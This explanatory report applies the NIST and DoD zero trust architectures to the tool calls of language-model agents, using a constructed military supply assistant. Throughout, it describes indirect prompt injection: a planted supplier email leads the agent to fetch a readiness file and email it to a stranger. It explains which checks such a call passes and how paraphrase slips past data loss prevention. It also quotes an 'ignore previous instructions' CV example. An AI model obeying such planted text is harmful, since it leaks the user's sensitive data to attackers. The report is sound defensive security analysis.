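# Applying the NIST and DoD zero trust architectures to the tool calls of language-model agents

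## Background: zero trust, tool-calling agents and injected instructions

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which a system checks every request for data or a service, regardless of who makes it or where on the network it comes from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies, published its account of zero trust in 2020. The US Department of Defense (DoD) has since written its own strategy and reference architecture.

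A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text and chooses actions, and other software carries those actions out. The agent may send an email or change a database record on behalf of someone with access rights on the network. It also reads whatever text arrives, which may include text that strangers wrote to take control of the model. Zero trust seems a natural defence because it checks requests even when they come from inside the network. How much it helps depends on what those checks can find out about a request, which is harder to establish when the request comes from an agent than when it comes from an employee at a keyboard.

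### From the perimeter to the single request

The older design puts the defences at the edge of the network. A firewall keeps outsiders out, and an employee who logs in can then reach a broad collection of machines and files. An attacker who gets past the edge has the same access and can move from machine to machine, which security engineers call lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), usually called NIST SP 800-207, counts lateral movement among the biggest challenges for federal agencies. The edge has also become hard to identify now that staff work from home, bring their own devices and keep data in cloud services.

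The idea of zero trust is older than the term. The DoD and its Defense Information Systems Agency published a design called "black core", which shifted the focus from securing the perimeter to securing individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicized the case against trusting a machine because of its location on the network. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust".

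Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain the problem with perimeter security. Passengers go through one security checkpoint to reach the boarding area, where everyone, including crew and airport employees, is trusted to the level that the checkpoint established. This makes the boarding area an implicit trust zone. The checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it, so making its decisions more specific requires shrinking the zone by moving the check closer to whatever needs protection. In the extreme case, a guard at each aircraft door would check whether each passenger may board that flight at that moment.

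In NIST's zero trust architecture, the subject is the person, program or device that asks for access, and the resource is the data or service it asks to use. The policy decision point (PDP) decides whether to allow the request, using a procedure that NIST calls the trust algorithm. The policy enforcement point (PEP) sits in the path of the request and lets it through or stops it, according to the PDP's decision. NIST took the terms PDP and PEP from the XACML access-control standard. A later edition of that standard, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), credits the terms to earlier work by two other standards groups. Separating the PDP from the PEP lets an organisation keep its rules in one place and enforce them at many points.

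With these parts, a zero trust system decides on each request separately and grants only the least privilege that the action needs, so a successful login in the morning is not enough to authorize a request in the afternoon. Rose and colleagues want each decision to consider the state of the device, the time, the subject's location and anything else that affects how far the request should be trusted.

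These definitions don't require a human requester, and NIST's subjects include applications and other non-human requesters. However, *Federal zero trust faces challenges with AI agents* (2026), an opinion article in Nextgov, argues that federal agencies built their zero trust deployments for a person who logs in and clicks at human speed, and whose permissions change slowly. The article predicts that these deployments will fail, but it does not fault the principles. The principles may not hold for agents as clearly as the article suggests, because of how an agent comes to make a request.

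### One pass through the agent loop

In a constructed example, a supply officer in a military unit asks an assistant to read the supplier emails and update the delivery dates. The assistant consists of a language model and an agent runtime, the software that runs the model in a loop, passes it text and executes its tool calls. It has six tools. `read_mail` and `send_mail` work on the officer's mailbox, `search_files` looks through the file store, `query_parts` looks up parts and their orders, and `update_delivery` and `delete_record` change the supply database.

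The loop that follows is much the same in most agents. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for OpenAI's programming agent Codex, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes it for the Claude models. In the officer's case it runs like this:

1. The runtime assembles a prompt. It contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the officer's request. Software converts all of it into one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text on which a language model operates.
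2. The model produces new tokens. They amount either to a final answer or to a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Here the model produces a call to `read_mail`.
3. The runtime executes the call and gets back the text of the emails.
4. The runtime appends that text to the prompt and sends the whole, now longer, prompt to the model.
5. The model produces its next step from everything in the prompt. It may call `query_parts` to find the order that an email refers to, and then `update_delivery` to enter the new date.

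The cycle repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call, and the runtime shows that message to the officer. A single request can take many rounds. Bolin mentions that one turn could include hundreds of tool calls, which the runtime has to be able to handle.

The third step matters most for access control. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model never runs anything on its own; it emits a request, which ordinary software either carries out or rejects. Even a model that is behaving badly cannot delete a record unless some program accepts its call to `delete_record` and acts on it. A PEP can therefore be placed outside the model to check these requests, which are small and well formed. However, model providers run some tools, such as web search, on their own servers, and those operations have usually finished before the customer's software receives anything. The final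 message to the officer is also not a tool call, so checking tool calls does not prevent a misleading answer.

Each tool also needs a connection to the system behind it. A common way to make one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, as Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, recounts, to connect AI applications with external systems. By July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project was reporting close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. In MCP a server offers tools and a client, normally part of the agent runtime, uses them. The client asks the server for its list of tools and gives the model their names and descriptions. When the model selects one, the client sends the server a message. For the officer's task, with some bookkeeping fields left out, it could look like this:

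```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_delivery",
    "arguments": { "order": "4471", "date": "2026-12-18" }
  }
}
```

The server carries out the request and returns a result, often plain text, which the client passes to the model. Since the July 2026 revision, each request has been self-contained, with the tool's name in a header that a gateway can check.

The message contains an order number and a date, but not the model's reasons for choosing them. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its understanding of the context and the user's prompts. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. If nobody is monitoring the calls, the context determines which tool the model uses, and by the fourth step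 that context includes the suppliers' emails.

### Instructions and data in one stream

At that point the prompt contains text from the developer, the officer and every supplier who wrote that morning. The runtime keeps some record of who wrote what. According to Bolin, each item in the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the content should have. A model trained on such roles will usually favour the higher one, but the roles are only guidance, and no separate mechanism stops the model from following an instruction in a supplier's email. Anthropic's interface returns the result of a tool call to the model in a message with the user role. The block is labelled as a tool result, but the supplier's email still arrives in the same kind of message as the officer's request.

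In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far and makes no distinction between data and instructions. In the article's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV against the requirements for a job. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated data in the CV as an instruction.

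Indirect prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, such as an email, that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the system and the user is innocent, whereas in direct prompt injection the attacker is the user and types the malicious text into the system. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the fault as planted text influencing the agent although its source has no legitimate authority to direct it. This is the most useful description for access control.

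In early 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Instructions hidden from human readers on a web page affected Bing Chat when a user had the page open beside it. The paper compares processing untrusted text with running a stranger's program, and shows that such text can control whether and how a model calls other software. It also describes a personal assistant that reads an email containing instructions, looks up private data and emails it out, all of which the supply officer's assistant has the tools to do.

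Engineers have made the mistake of mixing data with commands before. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. SS7, which became a standard in the 1980s, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine cannot read the contents of the field as a command.

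David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect a fix like SS7 for language models. The telephone switch did not need to understand the conversation, but the assistant has to understand the supplier's email to find the new date. Developers can make attacks less likely to work by training models to give priority to real instructions or by marking untrusted passages, but some risk remains, perhaps permanently. David C therefore puts more weight on deterministic safeguards outside the model, which limit what the system can do regardless of what the model has read. A PEP that applies fixed rules to tool calls is one such safeguard.

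### The planted email

One of the supplier emails contains planted instructions. Its author has no account on the unit's network and doesn't need one, because the assistant will fetch the email as part of its job. The assistant needs `read_mail`, `query_parts` and `update_delivery` to update the dates. It has the other three tools because the officer also uses it for other work.

The officer may send email to anyone, update deliveries, and read the unit's readiness file, which records how fit the unit is to deploy. The officer may not delete records or read other units' files. Suppose for now that the assistant has these same rights, and that a PEP checks every tool call against them before the call runs.

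When the planted text leads the model to issue a call, the call comes from the officer's genuine assistant and session, with no forged login or stolen password. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on shared supercomputers, calls this a hijacked authorized agent. The call passes authentication, the check on who is asking, because the credentials are valid, and it passes authorization, the check on what the subject may do, because the user has the permissions. Valenzuela's *The Agent Identity Problem*, written for the security training organisation SANS, also warns that agents pass identity checks and carry valid tokens.

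The clusters in the study by Li and colleagues are a hard case, though, because their file permissions usually follow the user. If someone works on three projects, their agent gets access to the data of all three at once. The officer's PEP can apply much finer rules because it receives each call separately, with the tool's name and all of its arguments. But it can't detect whether the email has influenced the model. Its protection therefore depends on which calls it would still allow if the planted text took over the model.

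## What NIST SP 800-207 requires and what it says about software agents

NIST SP 800-207 is guidance for civilian, unclassified systems, and it leaves much to the organisation that adopts it. It describes its seven central tenets as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. Rose and colleagues published it in August 2020, before language models were calling tools in ordinary offices, so applying each tenet to a call from the supply officer's assistant takes some interpretation.

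### The seven tenets

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource. The officer's mailbox, the file store and the supply database are all resources, and so is each server that offers tools. A tool is often a coarser unit than a resource. `search_files` reaches the readiness file and the canteen menu alike, so a rule about the tool alone cannot protect one and release the other.
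2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever on the network it takes place. A call from a runtime on the unit's own server gets the same scrutiny as one from a hotel. The tenet also asks for source authentication, which can establish that the officer's runtime sent the call, but not whose text prompted it.
3. The organisation grants access to each resource per session, with the least privilege that the task needs. Access to one resource does not carry over to another, so an approved `read_mail` does not authorize `update_delivery`.
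4. A dynamic policy determines access. It considers the state of the subject's identity, the application and the device, and it may add behaviour and circumstances such as the time or a reported attack. Least privilege applies to visibility as well as access, which suggests that the runtime should not even describe `delete_record` to a model that is only updating dates.
5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all its assets. The runtime and the tool servers need patching and watching, and the PDP may refuse calls from a runtime with a known vulnerability. A fully patched runtime can still have a planted email in its prompt.
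6. Authentication and authorization are dynamic, and the system enforces them strictly before it allows access. The PEP therefore has to hold each call until the decision arrives. Rose and colleagues mention events that could trigger a new check during a session, and modifying a resource is one of them, so a call to `update_delivery` would qualify.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its assets, network and traffic, and uses it to improve security. For an agent this means logging every call with its arguments and the decision, including the calls that the PEP refused.

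These requirements govern requests, but the author of the planted email never makes one. NIST SP 800-207 acknowledges that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on the general public. The organisation can apply them only to the assistant that reads what the public sends.

### What a session should mean for an agent

Tenet 3 is in tension with NIST's definition of zero trust. The definition refers to "least privilege per-request access decisions", whereas the tenet grants access per session and allows the system to have evaluated trust only "sometime recently". An organisation could follow the tenet by checking the assistant when it connects to the supply database and then letting through forty calls, but that would be hard to reconcile with the definition.

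Tenet 6 narrows the gap by calling for continual monitoring, with new checks when the policy requires them, such as after a certain time or unusual activity. Rose and colleagues want the policy to balance security against usability and cost. This compromise is reasonable for a human user, because what changes during a session is mostly the device, the location or the person using it, and occasional checks will catch much of that.

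Any tool result can change what an agent does next. After `read_mail` returns, the agent's next call may carry out instructions that a stranger put in an email, so a decision the PDP made before the agent read the email is a poor basis for allowing that call.

It therefore makes sense to separate an agent's authorization from its connection and proof of identity, which a session usually combines. The connection and proof of identity can last for a whole task, because the email doesn't affect them, but the authorization should last for one call. The seven tenets don't rule out an authorization that short, and it fits well with the self-contained requests in the current version of MCP. However, one turn may include hundreds of calls, and each needs a decision. SP 800-207 warns that delays in reaching the decision components hold up the work that depends on them, and advises organisations to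 provide enough capacity for the expected load.

NIST's design allows the system to close a connection once a workflow is complete, so the access that the assistant needed for today's delivery dates can end before it reads anything tomorrow.

### The policy engine, the policy administrator and the two planes

NIST divides the PDP into two components. The policy engine makes the decision and logs it, and the policy administrator carries it out by sending commands to the PEP. Some products combine the two.

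When the runtime sends a call to `update_delivery`, the PEP holds it and forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine runs the trust algorithm to decide whether to allow the call. If the engine allows it, the administrator generates any token the session needs and configures the PEP to open the path to the database. The administrator can close the path later, for instance after a security alert.

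These exchanges take place on the control plane, the channel for configuring the network and deciding on access. The data plane carries the organisation's work, including emails and database records. SP 800-207 requires the two planes to be at least logically separate. Ordinary machines and resources have no direct access to the control plane, while the PEP communicates on both.

NIST separates the control plane from the data plane to isolate the power to decide who gets access. A user's commands and a user's documents are both data-plane traffic in this scheme, so the separation still holds when a language model reads the officer's commands and the supplier's content in one stream of tokens. The planted email may cause a call to `delete_record`, but it cannot change the rule that the officer may not delete records, even if it has completely taken over the model. This separation is weaker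 than the one SS7 gave the telephone network.

Even this protection disappears if the control plane depends on the model, which can easily happen by accident. A developer might write the access rule ("never delete a record") into the prompt, where the model reads it alongside the email that contradicts it. Or the PDP might rely on the model for facts about the call, such as its purpose, but a model influenced by planted text can produce the label "routine delivery update" as easily as any other model. A second language model used as the policy engine has the same weakness if it also reads the email.

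The PDP has to read the arguments of the call, which the model wrote, but it can treat them as values to compare with a rule, for example by checking whether order 4471 belongs to the officer's unit. The other facts about the subject and the task should come from the identity system and from records that the model cannot edit.

### The trust algorithm

The policy engine decides using the trust algorithm, which takes five kinds of input. Suppose the planted email has led the model to call `send_mail` with the readiness file as the message and the attacker's address as the recipient.

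| Input | What it contains | What the policy engine finds |
|---|---|---|
| Access request | The resource requested, and details of the requesting software | An approved runtime is asking to send an email |
| Subject database | Accounts, attributes and privileges, sometimes with past behaviour | The officer may email anyone |
| Asset database | The known state of each device, for comparison with its observed state | The machine is healthy and up to date |
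| Resource requirements | Minimum conditions for access, such as the strength of the login or the sensitivity of the data | The officer has logged in as the mail system requires |
| Threat intelligence | Reports of current attacks and malware | Nothing, unless someone has already reported this attacker |

If the officer had wanted to send an email, the entries would look the same except for the arguments inside the access request. None of the five inputs records what the subject has been reading. Including that would be strange for an employee, but what an agent has been reading is the main thing that has changed.

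Rose and colleagues describe two ways to combine the inputs. A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions for each resource and allows the request only if it meets all of them. A score-based algorithm gives each input a value, weights the values and compares the resulting confidence level with a threshold for the resource. NIST prescribes no formula, but a simple version would be

C = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄ + w₅v₅

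where each v is the value of one input, between 0 and 1, and each w is its weight. Suppose that all five weights are 0.2 and the threshold is 0.7. If the access request scores 0 because the recipient looks wrong, and the other four inputs score 1, then C is 0.8 and the email goes out. Four clean inputs have outvoted the only one that could have revealed the problem. A criteria-based algorithm with a condition on the recipient would have stopped the call.

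With a score, the system can reduce access when confidence is too low instead of refusing it, for example by letting the assistant read delivery records but not change them. SP 800-207 favours scores that also consider history, because they adapt faster than fixed rules that administrators have to edit. For an agent, it seems safer to use fixed criteria to block the calls that must never go through, and to use scores only for the rest.

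The other choice is between a singular algorithm, which evaluates each request without regard to the subject's history, and a contextual one, which takes recent history into account. Both are compatible with per-request authorization, since a fresh decision can still draw on earlier requests. A singular algorithm can be faster, but Rose and colleagues warn that it may miss an attack that stays within the subject's allowed role. For example, an employee in human resources might normally open 20 to 30 staff records a day. If the number suddenly exceeds 100, a contextual algorithm may send an alert, but a singular one can't detect the increase because it evaluates each request separately.

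The planted email needs only two tool calls, one to `search_files` to fetch the readiness file and one to `send_mail` to send it away. Both are ordinary requests during office hours. SP 800-207 suggests that a contextual algorithm also helps against an attacker who stays close to the account's normal pattern. Its examples don't really support this, because each involves a departure from the pattern: too many records, requests after hours, or an accountant logging in at night from an unfamiliar location. Counting requests catches an attacker who asks for too many records, but to catch one who makes only a few ordinary requests, the algorithm would have to use the history in some other way, such as checking what the assistant had read before it sent the email.

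### Valid credentials and tricked agents

Section 5.3 of SP 800-207, on stolen credentials and insiders, comes closest to stating how much protection zero trust can give against a hijacked agent. It says that a well-built architecture should prevent lateral movement by keeping a compromised account away from resources outside its normal purview. It also says that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still reach whatever the account is entitled to. For example, someone who has both the credentials and the work computer of a human resources employee may still get into the employee database.

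The supply officer's assistant fits this description, although nobody has stolen the officer's credentials. The PEP will refuse a call to `delete_record` or a search in another unit's files, but it will allow the assistant to read the readiness file and send it to a stranger, because the officer is allowed to do both. Rose and colleagues suggest multifactor authentication to reduce the loss from a compromised account, but here the officer has already passed it and the attacker never logs in. It would help only if the system asked for it again before that call, because the officer could then see the call and refuse it.

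SP 800-207 predicts in the same section that attackers will concentrate on accounts with access to what they want. By that reasoning, an assistant with broad rights and an open mailbox is an attractive target, and it is easy to attack because anyone can send it an email.

Section 5.7 covers artificial intelligence and other software agents that manage security on a network, sometimes in place of a human administrator. It uses the government term non-person entity (NPE) for a program, service or device that has its own identity on a network. Rose and colleagues regard error as the biggest risk, because the agent may mistake harmless activity for an attack, or an attack for harmless activity. They add that an attacker who can interact with the agent could in theory "induce or coerce an NPE to perform some task" that the attacker has no right to perform, such as granting wider access.

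Greshake and colleagues demonstrated that outcome with planted text in early 2023. The 2020 passage doesn't describe that method. It points instead to weak authentication, since an agent may need only an API key (a secret string that identifies a program) where a person would need a multifactor login. A stronger login would not protect the agent from an email it reads after logging in. Rose and colleagues recommend regular retuning to reduce the agent's errors, but they offer no way to stop an attacker from tricking it.

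Compromising one of the agents in section 5.7 would also do more harm than compromising the supply officer's assistant. An agent that administers security can act on the control plane, so an attacker who tricks it may get the rules themselves changed, and every PEP will then enforce the wrong rules. The officer's assistant works on the data plane and can obtain only what the rules already allow. This is a good reason not to give an ordinary assistant any tool that changes permissions.

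SP 800-207 counts service accounts among its subjects and describes an attacker tricking a software agent. It doesn't discuss an agent that does ordinary office work and whose next request may depend on what a stranger has written to it. In ITPro's *Is your zero trust model prepared for modern threats?*, the cybersecurity professor Tom Vazdar says the original zero trust concept "never anticipated" AI agents and other non-human traffic. That is too strong if the original concept includes SP 800-207.

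### What NIST has added since 2020

NIST has not revised SP 800-207 for AI agents. In early December 2026 its website still presented the August 2020 text by Rose and colleagues. NIST has published supplements, including SP 800-207A, which covers cloud-native applications. The most practical is SP 1800-35, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, June 2025). This guide describes 19 example systems that NIST built in a laboratory with products from 24 technology companies.

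In the guide, the PDP keeps evaluating a session after it begins, and the organisation's policy determines how often the subject has to authenticate again. In two of the earliest systems, a session that failed these periodic checks would "eventually" end. That may be soon enough for an employee whose laptop is missing updates, but an agent can make dozens of calls between two checks. The guide also includes scenarios in which the system responds to an attempt to reach a forbidden resource by ending the subject's other open sessions. Under such a policy, the officer's assistant could also lose its access to the mailbox after a refused call to `delete_record`.

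The guide has a separate set of scenarios for software subjects, in which one service calls another through a programming interface. The system identifies and authenticates both services, and policy then determines whether the caller may have access. These calls resemble tool calls in form, but none of the guide's eight groups of use cases concerns a language-model agent. Access in the service scenarios depends on whether the calling service has the right to the resource, so an injected call from the officer's assistant can pass the check.

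Two other parts of the guide are more useful against injection. Borchert and colleagues want each decision to consider whether the request is warranted and fits the organisation's business process. A call to `send_mail` during a task about delivery dates would fail this test if the PDP had a reliable description of the task. The closest scenarios in the guide involve just-in-time privileges, which the organisation grants for one part of a business process and then revokes. *Architecture and Builds*, NIST's web supplement to the guide, describes the aim as giving a subject just enough privilege when the task needs it.

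The guide also includes a scenario in which a subject loses access to the public internet while it has a session open with highly classified data. A similar rule could stop the assistant from emailing a stranger while it has the readiness file open. With an agent, though, the restriction would have to last as long as the file's contents remain in the prompt. The runtime has already added them there, and the model can copy them into a later call even after the session with the file store has ended.

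Rules that depend on earlier calls are hard to apply when an organisation has several PDPs, as is often the case. In their laboratory work, Borchert and colleagues found that these PDPs do not typically share information. One may have data showing that a device is out of compliance, while another has data showing that its user has been behaving suspiciously. The officer's assistant works across a mailbox, a file store and a database in a single task. If each has its own PDP, none of the PDPs has the whole sequence of calls, so a contextual algorithm in any one of them has only part of the context.

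NIST has also begun work specifically on agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a NIST project on the identity and authorization of AI agents will apply SP 800-207 along with other guidelines. The project covers how to link an agent to the user who delegates access to it and how to log the agent's actions. In May, NIST (2026) reported on public comments about its Cyber AI Profile, which is meant to help organisations manage cybersecurity risks from AI. It concluded that the profile needed further revision to deal with agents.

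The identity project excludes external agents from untrusted sources. This exclusion doesn't apply to the planted email, because the email reaches the unit's own assistant as ordinary text. According to Hogan Lovells, the project's topics include the provenance of prompts and data sources, which would help inform policy decisions about what an agent does. Provenance would give the policy engine some of the information missing from the five inputs in SP 800-207.

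## What the DoD strategy and reference architecture add

The supply officer works for the DoD, which took its definition of zero trust from NIST SP 800-207 and built its own programme on it. The DoD's documents emphasize protecting the data itself more than NIST's do, which could matter a lot for an assistant whose requests always arrive with valid credentials. The DoD's documents differ in authority, and some are only advice.

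### Which documents bind and which advise

Of the main DoD zero trust documents, only Directive-Type Memorandum (DTM) 25-003 of July 2025 is an "issuance", the form DoD policy normally takes. The *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), which uses the DoD's secondary name, Department of War, recognises five types of issuance: directives, instructions, manuals, administrative instructions and directive-type memorandums. Memorandums from the Secretary can also set policy. According to ExecutiveGov, DTM 25-003 requires components (the military services, agencies and other parts of the department) to reach "target level" zero trust on both classified and unclassified systems.

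The memorandum was due to expire on 17 July 2026, and it is uncertain whether the DoD has since extended or replaced it. In May 2026 the official list, the Department of War's *Directive-Type Memorandums*, still showed the original date. Extensions are common, and the same list included a memorandum from 2013 that was on its sixth change. Officials propose cancelling any memorandum that is not extended, but the process can evidently take over a year, because one that had expired in January 2025 was still on the list.

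The remaining documents have less formal force:

- The Department of Defense's *Zero Trust Reference Architecture* (2022), now in version 2.0, describes the intended end state. By the DoD's definition, a reference architecture "guides and constrains" the designs that others base on it.
- The Department of Defense's *DoD Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), dated October of that year, sets goals and a schedule. It leaves the design to the components but requires them to align their designs and plans with it.
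- A list of capabilities and activities divides the strategy into 152 pieces of work. The Department of Defense later added an end state for each activity, because the first version had raised questions about what the activities were supposed to accomplish.
- The control overlays of 2024 adapt standard security controls to zero trust. According to GovCIO Media's *New Zero Trust Overlays Codify DOD Cybersecurity Strategy*, they ask components to standardize their implementation and help them find gaps.
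- The implementation guidelines that NSA (2026), the National Security Agency, published in January are advice to help organisations reach target level. They sort the 152 activities into five phases, which are a suggested structure and not doctrine.

The director of the NSA, rather than the DoD, sets zero trust guidance for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and command.

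Target level means completing 91 of the 152 activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. The other 61 belong to a later, advanced level. The deadline for target level is 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027, and *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025) applies it to all unclassified and secret networks. These slides, from the DoD's chief officer for zero trust, also describe a search through every existing directive and instruction for places to add zero trust principles. If the DoD completes that work, the binding rules will no longer depend on one memorandum. However, the number of completed activities is a poor guide to whether a PEP would stop a particular tool call.

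A second version of the strategy is overdue. In September 2025 Randy Resnick expected it by December or January, according to MeriTalk. By December the estimate had moved to around March 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2025). There is no clear sign that it has appeared. Two November reports on the DoD's zero trust work, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) and *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026), mention the 2027 deadline but no new strategy. SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent* lists weapons, industrial control equipment, internet-connected devices and critical infrastructure as planned additions, but not AI agents.

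### The tenets and principles

The Reference Architecture has five tenets:

- "Assume a hostile environment" means treating every user, device, application and NPE as untrusted.
- "Presume breach" means operating as though an adversary were already inside.
- "Never trust, always verify" means denying access by default, and explicitly authorizing every device, user, application and data flow with least privilege.
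- "Scrutinize explicitly" means judging each request on several attributes and letting access change with what the subject does.
- "Apply unified analytics" means logging every transaction and analysing the logs together.

Most of this is close to NIST's scheme, but two of the tenets add something for an agent. A unit that presumes a breach should presume that a planted email is already in the assistant's prompt, and choose its rules accordingly. The tenet about verification covers data flows as well as people and machines. Read literally, it would apply to the flow of supplier emails into the prompt, and the unit would need a reason to admit each one. But the assistant has to read the suppliers' emails to do its job. Authenticating the sender doesn't solve this, because a malicious email can come from a real supplier or from someone who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox.

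The seven principles are more concrete. No zone of the network counts as trusted. Systems enforce identity-based authentication and authorization for all access to infrastructure, data and services, and a separate principle applies the same rule to machines that communicate with each other. Authorization uses risk profiles, updated in near real time from the behaviour of users and devices. Sensitive data stays encrypted in storage and in transit. The organization monitors and analyses all events, and it manages and distributes policy centrally.

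Under the machine-to-machine principle, the officer's runtime and the supply database's tool server have to authenticate each other, even when both are in the same building. The encryption principle protects the assistant less than it protects a stored file, because the model cannot work on encrypted text and the runtime has to put the file's readable contents into the prompt.

### From the identity check to the data

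Suppose the planted email has led the assistant to call `search_files` for the readiness file. In the DoD's target environment the request would pass through several checks:

1. An identity service authenticates the officer and the NPE that is making the request. Other tools inspect the device for malware, vulnerabilities and missing security settings.
2. The first authorization decision considers the user and the device. It uses the user's level of access, the state of the device and recent activity, which together produce a confidence score.
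3. At a gateway, the PDP supplies the score, and the PEP applies the network policy and connects the runtime to the file store.
4. Inside the data centre, micro-segmentation limits which processes can communicate with each other. Further decision points for the resource and the application evaluate the person and the NPE together.
5. The last decision concerns the data. Access depends on the tags attached to the readiness file, and the system decrypts the file only if the policy allows it.

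Every enforcement point also sends its logs to a central system, where they are analyzed and the results feed back into the scores. If a request is flagged as suspicious, automated response tools can end the session, re-encrypt the data and have the PEPs deny future requests. This analysis runs alongside the request, in as near real time as possible. The readiness file may therefore already be in the prompt before these tools act, and re-encrypting the stored copy would not remove it from the prompt.

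If the officer had wanted the file, the first four steps would have had the same results, unless the recent activity looked odd. Only the last step examines what the assistant is about to receive. The Reference Architecture treats control based on user and device risk as the baseline for zero trust, and an organisation can reach that baseline without the other capabilities. An organisation that stops there will have only the checks that a hijacked assistant passes most easily.

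### Protection attached to the data

NIST counts data as a resource and includes its sensitivity in the trust algorithm. The DoD goes further and puts data at the centre of the design. It wants the protections on sensitive data to work even if the systems around them fail.

They start with data tagging, which attaches attributes to a document when someone creates or imports it. Three other technologies can act on the data:

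- Data rights management can allow or block opening, editing or copying a file.
- Data loss prevention can block access to data or its transmission.
- Dynamic data masking hides selected columns or tables when a query runs.

Tags also allow attribute-based access control (ABAC), in which rules refer to properties of the subject, action, resource and circumstances instead of a fixed list of roles.

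For the planted email, this would improve on a rule about the officer's rights, which lets `send_mail` carry the readiness file to a stranger. A loss prevention system could block the message because its text matches a protected file. However, the model writes the argument of `send_mail` itself and need not copy the file. It could write that the unit has too few working trucks to deploy before March. That sentence may contain no phrase from the file, and the DoD describes nothing that would ensure the file's tag follows the information into the message.

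The tags are more dependable when the assistant first asks for the data. Rights management could allow the officer to open the readiness file but refuse the assistant, and masking could remove the columns of a parts record that are unrelated to delivery dates. The model can't leak data it never receives, even in paraphrase. However, the assistant can then no longer help with legitimate work on the readiness file.

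All of this depends on the data being tagged. The Reference Architecture acknowledges that the DoD has data standards but implements them inconsistently. A rule based on tags would not protect an untagged copy of the readiness file, perhaps in someone's old email attachments.

### Separate confidence scores for the officer and the assistant

The DoD architecture tracks the identities of persons and non-person entities (NPEs) separately, so the officer would have one confidence score and the assistant, as an NPE, would have another. The system would then combine the scores where appropriate and compare the result with a threshold.

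Separate scores are useful because an agent's situation can change while its user's does not. If the assistant starts behaving strangely, the system can lower the assistant's score and restrict it while the officer continues the work manually. If the assistant used the officer's identity, the system would have to restrict both or neither.

The description of the scores leaves open how to combine them, and the choice can determine whether the combined score meets the threshold. Suppose the officer's score is P = 0.98, the assistant's score has fallen to N = 0.6, and the threshold is 0.7.

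| Method | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average, (P + N) / 2 | 0.79 | Allow |
| Product, P × N | 0.59 | Refuse |
| Lower of the two | 0.60 | Refuse |

The average has the same fault as the weighted sum in the NIST example, because a good score for the officer offsets a bad one for the assistant. For an agent, it seems safer to use the lower of the two scores.

A deeper problem is that the score in the Reference Architecture measures the likelihood that a user or NPE has the identity it claims. An assistant that follows the instructions in the planted email is still the officer's genuine assistant, so a correct score would be close to 1. Under the architecture, behaviour should also affect confidence, and software should compare each entity's activity with its normal baseline. That could lower the score of an assistant that suddenly reads hundreds of files, but like NIST's contextual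 algorithm, it would probably miss the two ordinary calls needed to carry out the email's instructions.

### Central policy with local detail

In its laboratory work, NIST found that an organisation's separate PDPs typically do not share information. The DoD's answer is to manage policy centrally and combine the logs. It expects to automate broad policies consistently across the department, while "mission owners", who are responsible for particular systems and their security, automate the detailed ones.

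This division suits an agent fairly well. The DoD might decide that no agent may send tagged data outside the department, and every PEP would enforce that. A unit should not be able to relax this rule to make its assistant more convenient. But only the supply unit knows that `update_delivery` should apply to its own open orders and that a new date should fall within the next year or so, and a central office could not write such rules for every unit's tools.

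Zero trust also takes skilled people. Harper reports that Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who directs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), called operating a zero trust environment "non-trivial" in November 2026 and argued that commands can't simply receive one without training. Writing local rules for an agent's tools would add to that work, since someone has to understand each tool well enough to decide which arguments are reasonable.

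### Where the parts of an agent fit

The DoD divides its zero trust work into seven pillars and draws them with data in the middle. The strategy bases its roadmap on these pillars, so a part of the agent system that belongs to no pillar may have no roadmap activity and nobody responsible for it.

| Pillar | Parts of the officer's system | What the DoD wants for them |
|---|---|---|
| User | The officer, and the assistant's own identity as an NPE | Continuous authentication and limits on privileges |
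| Device | The officer's laptop and the server that runs the agent runtime | Inspection, patching and an assessment at each request |
| Network and environment | Connections among the runtime, the gateways and the tool servers | Segmentation, so that each part reaches only what it needs |
| Applications and workload | The runtime, the tool servers and the software that runs the model | Vetted code, and proxies that can hold decision and enforcement points |
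| Data | The mailbox, the file store and the supply database | Tags, encryption, rights management and loss prevention |
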